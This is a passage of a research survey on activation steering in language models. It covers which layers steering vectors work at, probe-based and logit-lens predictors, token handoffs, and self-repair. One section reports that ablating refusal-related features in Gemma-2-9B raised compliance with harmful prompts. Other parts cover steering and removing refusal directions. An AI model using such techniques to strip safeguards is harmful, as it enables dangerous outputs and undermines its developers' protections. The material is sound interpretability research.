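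The effect is also less confined to a single layer than the main result suggests. Within the key layer of each model, three attention heads contributed most to the persona vector. In Qwen, trait scores dropped sharply when Izawa and colleagues switched off such heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, which they describe as the layers with significant amplification. Doing the same in layers 24 and 18 made almost no difference. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, they found several layers with such heads. A sharp turn at a single layer may be a feature of smaller models, or of how these ones are built.

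Even the position within a layer can matter, so a layer number alone doesn't fully specify where a vector was added. For sycophancy in Qwen, Izawa and colleagues compared adding the vector to the residual stream just after the attention step with adding it after the feed-forward step. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best trait scores achieved while the text remained coherent averaged 40.1 after the attention step and 22.7 after the feed-forward step.

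The original persona-vector study tested every fourth layer to choose where to steer. In Qwen, it chose layer 20 for most traits, the layer where Izawa and colleagues later found the sharp turn. In Llama, it chose layer 16, two layers after the turn. The search skipped layer 14, so the mismatch in Llama may only reflect the spacing of the layers tested.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer an explanation for why these layers work. They prompted a model with an instruction to show a trait and measured how much the instruction directly affected each layer's output. For each layer, they kept the incoming activations at the reply's tokens but replaced those at the instruction's tokens with activations from a run without the instruction. They took the resulting change in the layer's output as that layer's own contribution. This contribution varied greatly from token to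 token, but its average over tokens was large at some layers and small at others.

In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the steering layer from the original study was reportedly the last layer with a large contribution, or the one immediately after it. This makes sense because a vector extracted at that point contains nearly everything the model has taken from the instruction, and adding it there supplies that information in one step.

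The match in eight of nine combinations is weaker evidence than it seems. The nine combinations cover three models, and Heyman and Vandeputte note that the original study didn't evaluate one of them, Llama 3.2 3B. They set the steering layer for that model at 16 themselves. At most six combinations can therefore test the idea against a layer someone else chose, and those choices came from the search at intervals of four. Because the measure can be computed without steering, it would be useful to know whether it predicts the best layer in a model that nobody has swept yet.

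### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most sweeps use small open models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that vary a lot in emotionally neutral text.

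The emotion study used a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of its results. It gives evidence that layers around this depth represent the emotion that shapes the model's upcoming words. However, its analyses of the model's preferences pointed to the middle layers. These preferences were measured by having the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converting the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2465 for being trusted with something important.

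They then steered half of the activities across those middle layers, on the tokens that name each activity. The vector for "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the vector for "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion's natural activation had predicted the model's preferences.

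The same set of emotion vectors therefore had two useful depths in one model. This is plausibly because the model has to compare the activity in the question with the alternative before choosing, so a change at the activity's tokens must come early enough for later layers to use it. Steering the emotional tone of the next word can happen closer to the output. Sofroniew and colleagues set the strength at each layer to half the average norm of the residual stream there, which avoids the dose problem found in the Llama 2 transfer test. But they steered several layers together, so the result doesn't show which layers were necessary.

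### Why "use the middle layer" is a weak rule

Many researchers steer at a middle layer by default, and some evidence supports this. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, steered Gemma 2 2B towards refusing malicious instructions at each of its 26 layers. Steering worked best at about layers 8 to 13 and less well on either side, and they concluded that the middle layers are the most effective. However, their test left little room for differences between layers, because the model already refused 94% of 200 malicious prompts without steering, so steering could add at most 12 refusals.

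None of these sweeps found its best results in the first few layers. Their apparent agreement about late layers is less informative, because Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of each network in advance, and the layer-13 vector of Panickssery and colleagues gave a weaker push the later they added it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* did include late layers in its sycophancy search, and selected layer 24 or 28 of 32.

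The refusal table gives a rough test of the rule. In ten of the 13 models, the chosen layer lies in the middle third of the network. The exceptions are the three models with 80 layers, so the rule fails in the largest networks, where sweeps take the most compute and a shortcut would help most. The chosen layers in these models were 21, 25 and 62, which fall on both sides of the midpoint at layer 40, so moving the default earlier or later wouldn't fix this.

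A model also has no single best layer. In Llama 2 13B, Ghandeharioun and colleagues got their strongest effects near layer 13, and Panickssery and colleagues usually got theirs at layer 14 or 15, while Arditi and colleagues chose layer 26 for refusal. Panickssery and colleagues had also tested refusal, and its peak was close to the peaks for their other six behaviours. The two refusal studies took their vectors from different tokens, added them at different tokens and judged success differently, so a "best layer for refusal in Llama 2 13B" is the best layer only for one complete procedure.

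Steering only the best layer may also have a much weaker effect than steering every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt, then compared adding a vector at a single layer with adding one at every layer. At the same level of coherence, steering every layer instead of one raised the average trait score from 79 to 99 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 72 to 96 in Qwen2.5-7B. A weak result at one layer can therefore understate how much steering can change the model's behaviour.

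The biggest problem with the rule is that "the middle" covers many layers, while the band of layers that works can be narrow. In Qwen2.5-7B, the halfway point is layer 14, six layers before Izawa and colleagues saw the persona direction settle. In SmolLM3-3B, Yang and colleagues got a null result at layer 12 and a large effect at layer 15, and a paper's methods section could describe either as a middle layer.

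## Can steering fail because the concept is not yet in a usable form at that layer?

The best layer was not near the start of the network in any of the sweeps described so far. The usual explanation is that the model hasn't formed the concept that early. This can mean three different things, which predict different failures.

The model may not represent the concept at the layer and token position where the vector is extracted. For example, if the model doesn't yet represent sycophancy at layer 3, taking the difference of means there still produces a vector, because any two sets of prompts differ somehow, but that vector won't represent sycophancy.

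Steering may also fail because the concept is present in a form that later layers don't respond to. The activations at layer 3 may already differ between sycophantic and honest examples, so the steering vector v captures a real difference, but the model may use the concept only after converting it into another direction. The gradient in the first-order formula then has almost no component along v.

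Finally, a researcher may take a good vector from layer 15 and add it at layer 3. This is less likely to cause a null than one might expect, because the residual stream carries the vector forward. For the steering to fail, later layers must cancel the vector, early layers must process it in a way that disrupts its effect, or the stream must grow so large that the vector is too small by comparison to matter. Adding a vector early can work, as the layer-13 vector from Llama 2 did at earlier layers. The added vector doesn't have to be in the form that later layers use, either. The early-layer vectors of Sinii and colleagues were not in that form, but in Qwen2.5-Math-7B they ended up favouring similar output tokens to vectors trained for later layers.

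### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* develops the idea that a concept can be present but unusable. It introduces the Linear Accessibility Profile, a set of measurements that a researcher can make at each layer before steering. The main one uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate residual stream, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. For a set of prompts that each have a one-token answer, the profile uses these scores:

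A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts where the top-scoring token in Norm(h^(ℓ)) W is the correct answer

A_mlp(ℓ) = the same share after replacing h^(ℓ) with h^(ℓ) + f(h^(ℓ))

Δ(ℓ) = A_mlp(ℓ) − A_lin(ℓ)

Here h^(ℓ) is the stream at the last token of the prompt, and f is a small neural network trained on 80% of the prompts to correct the stream so that the unembedding can decode the answer from it. A large gap, Δ, means a nonlinear probe can recover the answer but the unembedding can't yet decode it without that correction. The profile also includes λ, which measures how much a small random change at that layer alters the final scores.

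The paper tested five kinds of prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers numbered from 0. These are its results for 831 arithmetic prompts such as "2 + 5 =", with gaps computed before rounding:

| Layer | Logit lens (A_lin) | Nonlinear probe (A_mlp) | Gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.000 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 19 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| 21 | 0.264 | 0.874 | 0.611 |
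| 22 | 0.545 | 0.904 | 0.359 |
| 23 | 0.686 | 0.886 | 0.200 |
| 24 | 0.643 | 0.880 | 0.238 |
| 25 | 0.573 | 0.850 | 0.277 |

At layer 18, the nonlinear probe finds the right answer for 88% of prompts and the logit lens finds it for none. The probe's score hardly changes after that, while the lens score rises from almost zero at layer 20 to 69% at layer 23. The model may have computed the answer by layer 18 and used the next five layers to convert it into a form that its output can use. The probe first passes 50% at layer 11, ten layers before the lens passes 10%. The delay is 18 layers for sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," but there is no delay for opposites, plurals and analogies.

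The paper divides layers into three regimes. If the nonlinear probe scores low, the concept is absent and no steering method can work. If the probe scores high but the lens scores low, the concept is present but difference-of-means steering will fail, though a nonlinear method might work. If both score high, difference-of-means steering should work. The reasoning is that steering towards an answer works when the vector, passed through the unembedding, favours the answer's token.

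The middle regime depends on what a high probe score means. With about 2.4 million parameters, the network f might work out 2 + 5 from numbers that the stream carries, in which case the model hasn't computed the answer. The probe's success on sequences at layer 1 makes this more plausible. Probes can also score well by learning which answers are common. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained a similar network to name the colours of objects, and the right answer was among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time. The network scored at least as well when Nadaf shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the objects.

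### Does the profile predict where steering works?

To test the profile, the paper computed a vector for one answer in each family. For arithmetic, the vector was the average activation on prompts whose answer is 9 minus the average on the other prompts. Adding this vector at layer 23 on prompts with other answers raised the probability of "9" by 24 percentage points. Adding it at layer 13, the middle of the network, raised the probability by 0.6 points. In the other four families, steering at the middle layer had no effect.

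Another test steered prompts about London towards Paris. With the vector added at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13 did not change the completion. In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering worked at layer 13 but had no effect at layer 8. A researcher who followed the middle-layer rule would have got a false null in both models.

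The paper attributes these middle-layer failures to the answer being present but not yet in a usable form, saying that the nonlinear probe scores above 0.7 at layer 15 in all five families. Its other results contradict this for word transformations and analogies, where the probe doesn't exceed 0.65 at any layer and passes 0.5 only at layers 19 and 20. For those two families, the vector may have failed at the middle layers because the answer wasn't there to extract.

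An ordinary linear probe did not reliably show which layers were best for steering. The probe, a logistic regression classifier, scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including layer 0, yet steering vectors from early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the probe's highest-scoring layer raised the probability of the target answer, "November", by only 0.4 points, compared with 35 at the best layer for steering. But for arithmetic, the probe's highest-scoring layer gave 11 points, compared with 13 at the best layer. The probe's scores may also overstate how well it worked. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November", so unless the paper balanced the two groups, a classifier that always predicted "not November" would have been right 98% of the time.

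The profile's strongest result is that it helps predict which concepts can be steered at all. For 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe versus Asia and solid versus liquid, the paper compared each concept's highest lens score at any layer with its largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

Part of that correlation is trivial, because a concept that the lens never detects usually can't be steered either and contributes a pair of values near zero. In Gemma-2-2B, half of the concepts had a peak lens score of 0.11 or less, and the correlation fell to 0.52 among the 12 concepts above 0.1. It stayed at 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 in Qwen2.5-7B, the two largest models, so the trivial cases don't fully explain it.

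Steering strength may also be part of the explanation. The paper added each vector at its natural length, which in Gemma-2-2B was 149 for the arithmetic vector, 14 for the even-or-odd vector, and 2.4 for the natural-or-artificial vector. The last two had almost no effect, but they were also by far the shortest.

The bigger limitation is that every answer is a single token. The lens measures whether the stream already points at the answer's token, and the steering test measures whether that token becomes more likely, so late layers have an advantage almost by construction. A vector for "November" added at layer 5 has to compete with all the later computation that produces "April" as the next month. Both the lens score and the steering effect rise with depth. Across layers and families, their correlation is 0.78, and it falls to 0.51 after controlling for depth.

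The same paper found that refusal doesn't follow the late-layer pattern. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.8% accuracy at the middle layer, and steering worked well from layer 8 onwards. For refusal, the paper replaced the lens score with a measure of how well the direction separates the two kinds of prompt, so this result doesn't show that the lens can predict where steering refusal works. The separation measure is closer to the linear classifier that the paper had found uninformative for facts, but for refusal it had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect over the eight layers tested.

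### Answers, tasks and traits

The results for facts probably don't conflict with the mid-depth peaks for sycophancy and other traits, because a vector can represent either an answer, such as "Paris", or something more like an instruction, such as "name the capital" or "flatter the user". An instruction has to be added early enough for the remaining layers to carry it out, while an answer only has to reach the output.

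Nadaf tested the second kind of vector, called a function vector. To make one for a task such as naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of prompts that contain worked examples, then subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding the vector to a new prompt without examples should make the model do the task. The study covered 12 tasks in six models and searched over layers and coefficients.

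In the 32-layer base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the capitals vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, and the best layer averaged 6.5 across different wordings of the prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* studied the same model, but its lens score for geography peaked at layer 25, and steering effects closely followed that score. Both studies used prompts with short factual answers, so answer length can't explain the gap between their best layers. The more likely reason is that the capitals vector gives the model a task, while the geography vector gives it the answer.

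Nadaf's results also contradict the rule that a vector must favour the right tokens when passed through the unembedding. Vectors with over 90% accuracy mostly favoured unrelated word fragments. Not all the vectors worked best very early, though. The best layer averaged 11 for antonyms in the base model and about 14 for past tenses in the instruction-tuned version.

Nadaf also argues that steering succeeds where the logit lens can't find the answer at any layer, which was the case in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. This evidence is weaker. For capitals in base Llama, the right token was among the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts without steering and 7.8% with it. At the last layer, the lens is essentially the model's own prediction, so these figures are hard to reconcile with a steered model that usually names the right capital. The likely reason is that the steering test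 counted the answer anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens test counted only the answer's first token, and only as a prediction for the next position. This problem doesn't affect the finding that early layers steer best, which doesn't depend on the lens.

Traits resemble tasks more than answers, because the model has to combine "be flattering" with the user's question before it can choose any words. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) steered eight personality tendencies, trying every layer at several strengths. The effective layers were roughly 5 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 6 to 15 in Qwen3-8B and 9 to 16 in Gemma-3-4B, and later layers worked much less well. *PERSONA* (2026) found a deeper peak for personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B, where layer 20 of 28 worked best of the five layers tested. It used the same coefficient at every layer, so dose may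 explain some of the difference between layers.

Direct evidence also shows that the logit lens is the wrong test for this kind of steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered the emotional tone of text written by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer multimodal model, and used the lens to track the word for the target emotion. Up to layer 22, the word typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary, and it first entered the top 50 at layer 23. Steering worked best at about layers 17 to 20, which a researcher would have skipped by waiting for the word to rank highly.

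### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Testing steering at every layer takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train a probe at each layer and steer where the probe is most accurate. *Stories in Space* chose layer 9 this way, but the vector faded within a few layers. Steering a range of layers instead carried the effect through to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut directly. They trained probes to recognise five emotions, then steered one layer at a time and had a separate classifier rate the emotion in the model's text. Before comparing the layers, they decided that either of two results would show that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where steering works: a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers, or a distance of at least five layers between their peaks.

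| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers) | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers) | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

All three models met the distance criterion and missed the correlation criterion. The best layers for probing and steering differ, but layers where the probe works better also tend to steer somewhat better. In MiniCPM, unlike the other two models, the probe peaks at an earlier layer than steering does. This result deserves little weight because steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers together had no clear effect, so its steering peak may be mostly noise.

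Wang and colleagues say that steering in the right place is 26 times as strong as steering at the probe's best layer, but that figure compares steering four layers at once with steering layer 27 alone. Steering only layer 18 raised the joy score by 0.15, about seven times the 0.02 at layer 27, though with 30 prompts the confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, so a vector added to its output can only shift the scores of the next token. Steering would probably do badly there even if the concept were in a usable form.

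They suggest that steering depends on both how readable the concept is and how many layers remain:

steering effect at ℓ ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at ℓ − θ) × max(0, last layer − ℓ − τ)

The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The formula's thresholds, θ and τ, were fitted separately for each model. The formula then predicted the steering peak exactly in Qwen (layer 20), but was off by one layer in Phi-4 (predicting layer 16) and by nine in MiniCPM (predicting layer 10). The exact match in Qwen is weak evidence because each model has two adjustable thresholds and only one peak to match.

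Results from speech recognition vary even more. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tested whether adding vectors for speakers' characteristics could reduce transcription errors for groups that the systems serve badly. For sex or gender in Whisper-medium, probe accuracy and the benefit of steering had a correlation of 0.004 across layers and peaked at layers 9 and 23, respectively. For age in HuBERT-large, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at adjacent layers, 13 and 12.

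These correlations are hard to compare with the others. In the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a second run, steering never cut the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, so very small differences may have determined which layer counted as the "best steering layer". Steering also counted as successful only if it reduced transcription errors, which requires the characteristic to be a cause of those errors. A vector could change how the model represents a speaker's age without reducing errors.

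A probe's best layer can also be nearly arbitrary. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three concepts in three models and found that the probe's score varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When scores are this close, small errors can move the probe's best layer by many layers, so a large gap between the best layers for probing and steering is little evidence of how the model works.

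A measure that levels off less easily than probe accuracy may better predict where to steer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) used d′, which measures how far apart two groups of activations lie relative to their spread. d′ can keep rising after a probe separates the groups perfectly, so it can distinguish between layers with the same perfect accuracy. Across several behaviours in three models, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ gave 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. Results for hallucination fell furthest short in every model. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so it's unclear whether d′ works as well for free text, but the results suggest that reading activations can help a researcher choose where to steer.

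### Readable before causal

Several studies report that a concept becomes readable before it has any causal effect. But two of them found this delay over the course of training, not the delay from earlier to later layers that would explain many early-layer null results.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints in their training. A probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly at the first checkpoint, step 1,000. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at the layer where the probe was most accurate. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no larger effect than adding random directions. In four of the other five, all early in training, steering pushed the model away from the right answer.

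Xun steered at only one site per test, chosen for its probe score, so the study can't show whether another layer would have worked. It is also hard to tell whether the steering was strong enough. Xun tried several strengths and found no trend, but the vector had a length of one before scaling, and the residual streams of other models of similar size have lengths in the tens or hundreds. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers were barely better than chance, so the probe was probably detecting a superficial feature of the prompts rather than knowledge the model could use. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction, but Xun rates it as weak.

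She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, steered saved training checkpoints of CrystalCoder towards anger. Steering did nothing until about 68% of the way through training, even though the model could already express anger when prompted. After that, the effect of steering rose sharply. But until about 48% of the way through, the extracted anger vector looked like noise at every layer, so the null results from that period probably reflect bad vectors.

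*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) measures how many layers pass between a model encoding an attribute and using it. The paper studied how a model infers a user's expertise. A probe read this attribute best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. Injecting the same difference in activations past the midpoint of the network recovered most of the effect, which began near layer 36. A control attribute showed no such delay, and the paper suggests that models may use attributes sooner when the text states them explicitly.

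This is the clearest example of a false null at a layer where the concept is easy to read, but it covers only one inferred attribute. The model the researchers probed had also written the conversations, so it may partly have been recognising its own style. The result also doesn't show why steering failed. The later layers may need the information in a different form, or the layers in between may have drowned out the change or removed it.

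## Can steering fail because the model has already used the concept or undoes the change?

Steering can leave the reply unchanged even when the vector represents the right concept in a form that the model uses. The model may already have computed the decision that depends on the concept by the steered layer. It may have copied the information to another token, so that later layers no longer read it from the steered token. Or later layers may cancel the change before it reaches the output.

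At a single site, these causes all produce the same null. They differ in what a layer sweep would show, and a different measurement identifies each one:

| Cause | Pattern in a layer sweep | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has already computed the decision | The effect disappears past some layer, at every token | Add the vector, subtract it at a later layer, and check whether the effect survives |
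| The information has moved to another token | The effect falls at one token and rises at another | Repeat the sweep at each token |
| Later layers cancel the change | Little effect at early layers and more at later ones, where fewer layers remain to cancel it | Compare probe readings at each later layer with and without steering |

Cancellation is therefore mainly a problem for vectors added early. When steering gets weaker with depth, one of the other two causes is more likely, or the dose may be too small.

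### The information moves to another token

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and let them write the second line. They wanted to know whether the model keeps reading the rhyme from the last word, "fright", or stores it at the newline token that follows.

Ma and Rui computed difference-of-means vectors between ten rhyme schemes, with a separate vector for each layer and token. They added each vector at the layer and token it was computed from, with a coefficient of 1.5, and counted how often the second line ended in the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, steering at the last word worked in the early layers but lost its effect sharply around layer 30. Steering at the newline became effective at the same depth, and between layers 30 and 40 it produced the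 new rhyme 85 to 95% of the time. They call this shift from the last word to the newline a handoff.

Sweeping the layers at only one of these tokens would be misleading. A sweep at the last word would suggest that the rhyme stops mattering halfway through the network. If the sweep covered only the newline, it would suggest that the model has no usable representation of the rhyme before about layer 30, even though another token has represented it for many layers by then.

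Steering at the newline does not work in every model. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had no effect at any layer, while steering at the last word worked at every layer tested. A researcher could not have predicted this failure from probes, because they could read the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest models of all three families.

Activation patching led to the same conclusion. Ma and Rui replaced the newline's activation with one from a prompt that had a different rhyme. At the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in 63% of completions, though the confidence interval is wide (48 to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. None of the other 13 models showed a clear effect. In Gemma-3-27B, they traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only those five heads switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, but patching any one of them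 had no measurable effect.

They also patched each token at all layers at once. Patching the last word this way succeeded 85% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but this mostly shows how reliably the model rhymes, because each pair of rhyming prompts differed only in that word. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that if two prompts differ only at certain tokens, replacing those tokens' keys and values at every layer with the other prompt's must reproduce the other prompt's output, even in an untrained model.

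Handoffs also occur in smaller models, on other tasks. *MicroLens* (2026) used question-and-answer prompts with Gemma-3-4B, where Ma and Rui had found no handoff for rhymes. When the question was "Russia", replacing that token's activation with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Japan changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo at layers up to 21. From layer 22 onward, the replacement no longer changed the answer, because information about the country had already passed to later tokens.

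The study also edited individual words, using a tool that identifies likely words from intermediate activations. In a prompt asking for antonyms, swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the tool couldn't yet detect either word, and by layer 21 the model had already passed the word's information to later tokens. Swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" never worked, because the tool didn't clearly detect "comfortable" until layer 23, after that transfer. A researcher could sweep every layer at that token and still get a false null with this kind of edit. Copying the whole activation might still have worked, since it doesn't require detecting the word.

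Some of these windows are so narrow that a coarse sweep can miss them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how models assemble words split into several tokens. In five-token words, each intermediate token passed on information within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each token. A sweep that tests every fourth layer could skip such a window.

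Even a sweep over every layer and token may miss an effect if it changes only one token at a time. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) ran such a sweep on a model that takes both images and text. Changing an intermediate result that the model needed for its answer had an effect at one token around layer 20, and at a later colon token from layer 23. Changing any single token between those two did not affect the answer at any layer, so the paper infers that several tokens carried the information jointly. Similarly, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), patching the attention output of layer 18 had no visible effect at the prompt's final token alone, but did when applied to all 34 tokens.

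### Later layers cancel the change

*Stories in Space* describes an apparent case of a model undoing a steering change. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rated short stories for emotions such as happiness after each sentence, and the researchers trained probes to predict those ratings from its activations. They then used a probe's weights as the steering vector. When they added the vector at one layer, it faded from probe readings within a few layers and the ratings did not change. Steering every layer from 7 to 14 did change the ratings. The paper attributes the single-layer failure to self-repair.

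That explanation is incomplete, because difference-of-means vectors for the same concepts worked at a single layer. If the model had a general way of restoring its estimate of happiness, it should have cancelled those vectors too. The probe's weights may instead have pointed along a direction that predicts the ratings without influencing them. Steering eight layers also adds much more in total than steering one, which may partly explain why it worked.

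A probe signal can also fade without any layer removing the vector, because the residual stream grows across layers and the vector becomes smaller relative to it. To check for removal, a researcher can subtract the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each later layer and measure how much of the difference still lies along the original vector. This amount falls if later layers cancel the vector, but not if the vector is only diluted.

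The evidence of self-repair is stronger in diffusion language models, which start with a reply of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, keep an internal estimate of how much of the reply is complete. They steered this estimate by replacing the average activation for one stage with the average for another, at every token. In the final layers, steering towards a later stage made the models more confident in their predictions. In the early layers, this steering had about as much effect as a random vector of the same size.

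To explain the null result from steering at an early layer, Rulli and colleagues steered LLaDA at layer 6 and used probes to track the estimate through the remaining layers. The estimate drifted back towards its normal value and had almost reached it by the final layers. Only extreme targets, such as a fully completed reply, left a lasting difference.

The researchers steered every token, so information passing from one token to another can't explain this null. They conclude that the models recompute the estimate several times across the layers. This makes sense because the blank tokens are still in the input to be counted. The prompt doesn't fix a trait such as sycophancy in the same way, so a model may have less to restore after a researcher steers it, but that is only a guess.

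The effects of some vectors added at early layers do persist through later ones. Sinii and colleagues measured the changes that their trained vectors caused in later layers. The alignment of those changes weakened gradually but never fell below a cosine of 0.3, and it rose again towards the end of the network. Training may favour vectors that later layers don't cancel, because a cancelled vector can't improve the model's accuracy, but taking a difference of means involves no such selection.

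### Recovery partway through a reply

A model can also recover from steering partway through its response. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain how to do various things while adding an unrelated vector at every generated token. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many directions that often correspond to recognisable topics. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It started explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a more relevant answer.

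Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. These figures count only explicit restarts, so recoveries without one may be more common. But a rate of 3.8% is far too low to turn a strong steering effect into a null. Recoveries matter more for scoring, because a judge who reads only the end of a reply will see less of the steering than one who reads all of it.

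Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a correction, so the restarts also don't show that the model detects the added vector. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered replies and had the same model continue them without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in a matched test with steering.

It's harder to explain why the model then stays on topic while the steering continues. On a relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The model's own correction may provide better context than a generic opening, or other internal processes may help counteract the vector.

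The choice of layer may have made resistance look more common than it usually is. The autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added its vectors at layer 33, where the recoveries were clearer. They suggest that an earlier injection leaves more layers to process the change and perhaps correct it, which would be consistent with cancellation. They also warn that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias, although they settled on layer 33 before running their main ablation experiments. In Gemma-2-27B, they also chose layer 22 over layer 34 because it produced more recoveries. The reported rates are therefore probably closer to the maximum than to those at a typical layer.

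### The decision has already been made

Once a model has computed whether to refuse, a later intervention might change only how it phrases the refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) provide some evidence of this from Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model. At layers 9, 20 and 31, they switched off the 250 autoencoder features most associated with harmful requests. Another model then rated the replies to 20 harmful prompts for compliance on a scale from 0 to 5 and classified each one. Without the intervention, all the replies were outright refusals.

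| Layer | Rise in compliance | Outright refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | 0.75 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Intervening at layer 31 could still affect refusal itself, raising compliance almost as much as at layer 20. But more of the change at layer 31 was in wording. The model often replaced "I cannot provide instructions" with impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". The leading features also changed with depth, from things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9 to apologies and safety warnings at layer 31.

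This is only suggestive, since the differences between layers 20 and 31 are two or three replies out of 20. In one small chat model, removing the refusal direction mattered only in a narrow band of middle layers, which fits the idea that later layers mostly implement a decision computed earlier.

A direction can also reflect a decision without helping to produce it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied how a model settles on one of two answers. Across 30 items, the model's preference for the first word of one answer became readable at a median layer of 4.5, but a direction that the researchers had associated with commitment appeared only at layer 11. They interpret this direction as a readout of the earlier preference. If they are right, steering along it may not change that preference.

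Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested when a model has finished using a vector in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They added function vectors for word tasks, such as translation, and subtracted them again at later layers. The effect should survive the subtraction if the model has already used the vector to form its own representation of the task. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited to subtract the vector until layers 22 to 24 of Qwen2.5-7B or 18 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B.

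Both models therefore kept depending on the vector until late in the network, which is evidence against the idea that a model quickly converts an added vector into a lasting representation of its own. This doesn't identify the exact layer where the decision was made, because comparison vectors of the same size also began to have lasting effects, in some cases as early as layer 8.

Some decisions can still be changed at late layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer token at four depths. In the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model it tested, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one reasoning test, and the effect was largest at late layers. A direction for the answer token would be expected to have its largest effect there, so this result may not apply to directions for traits or attitudes.

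### Is a late injection simply too weak?

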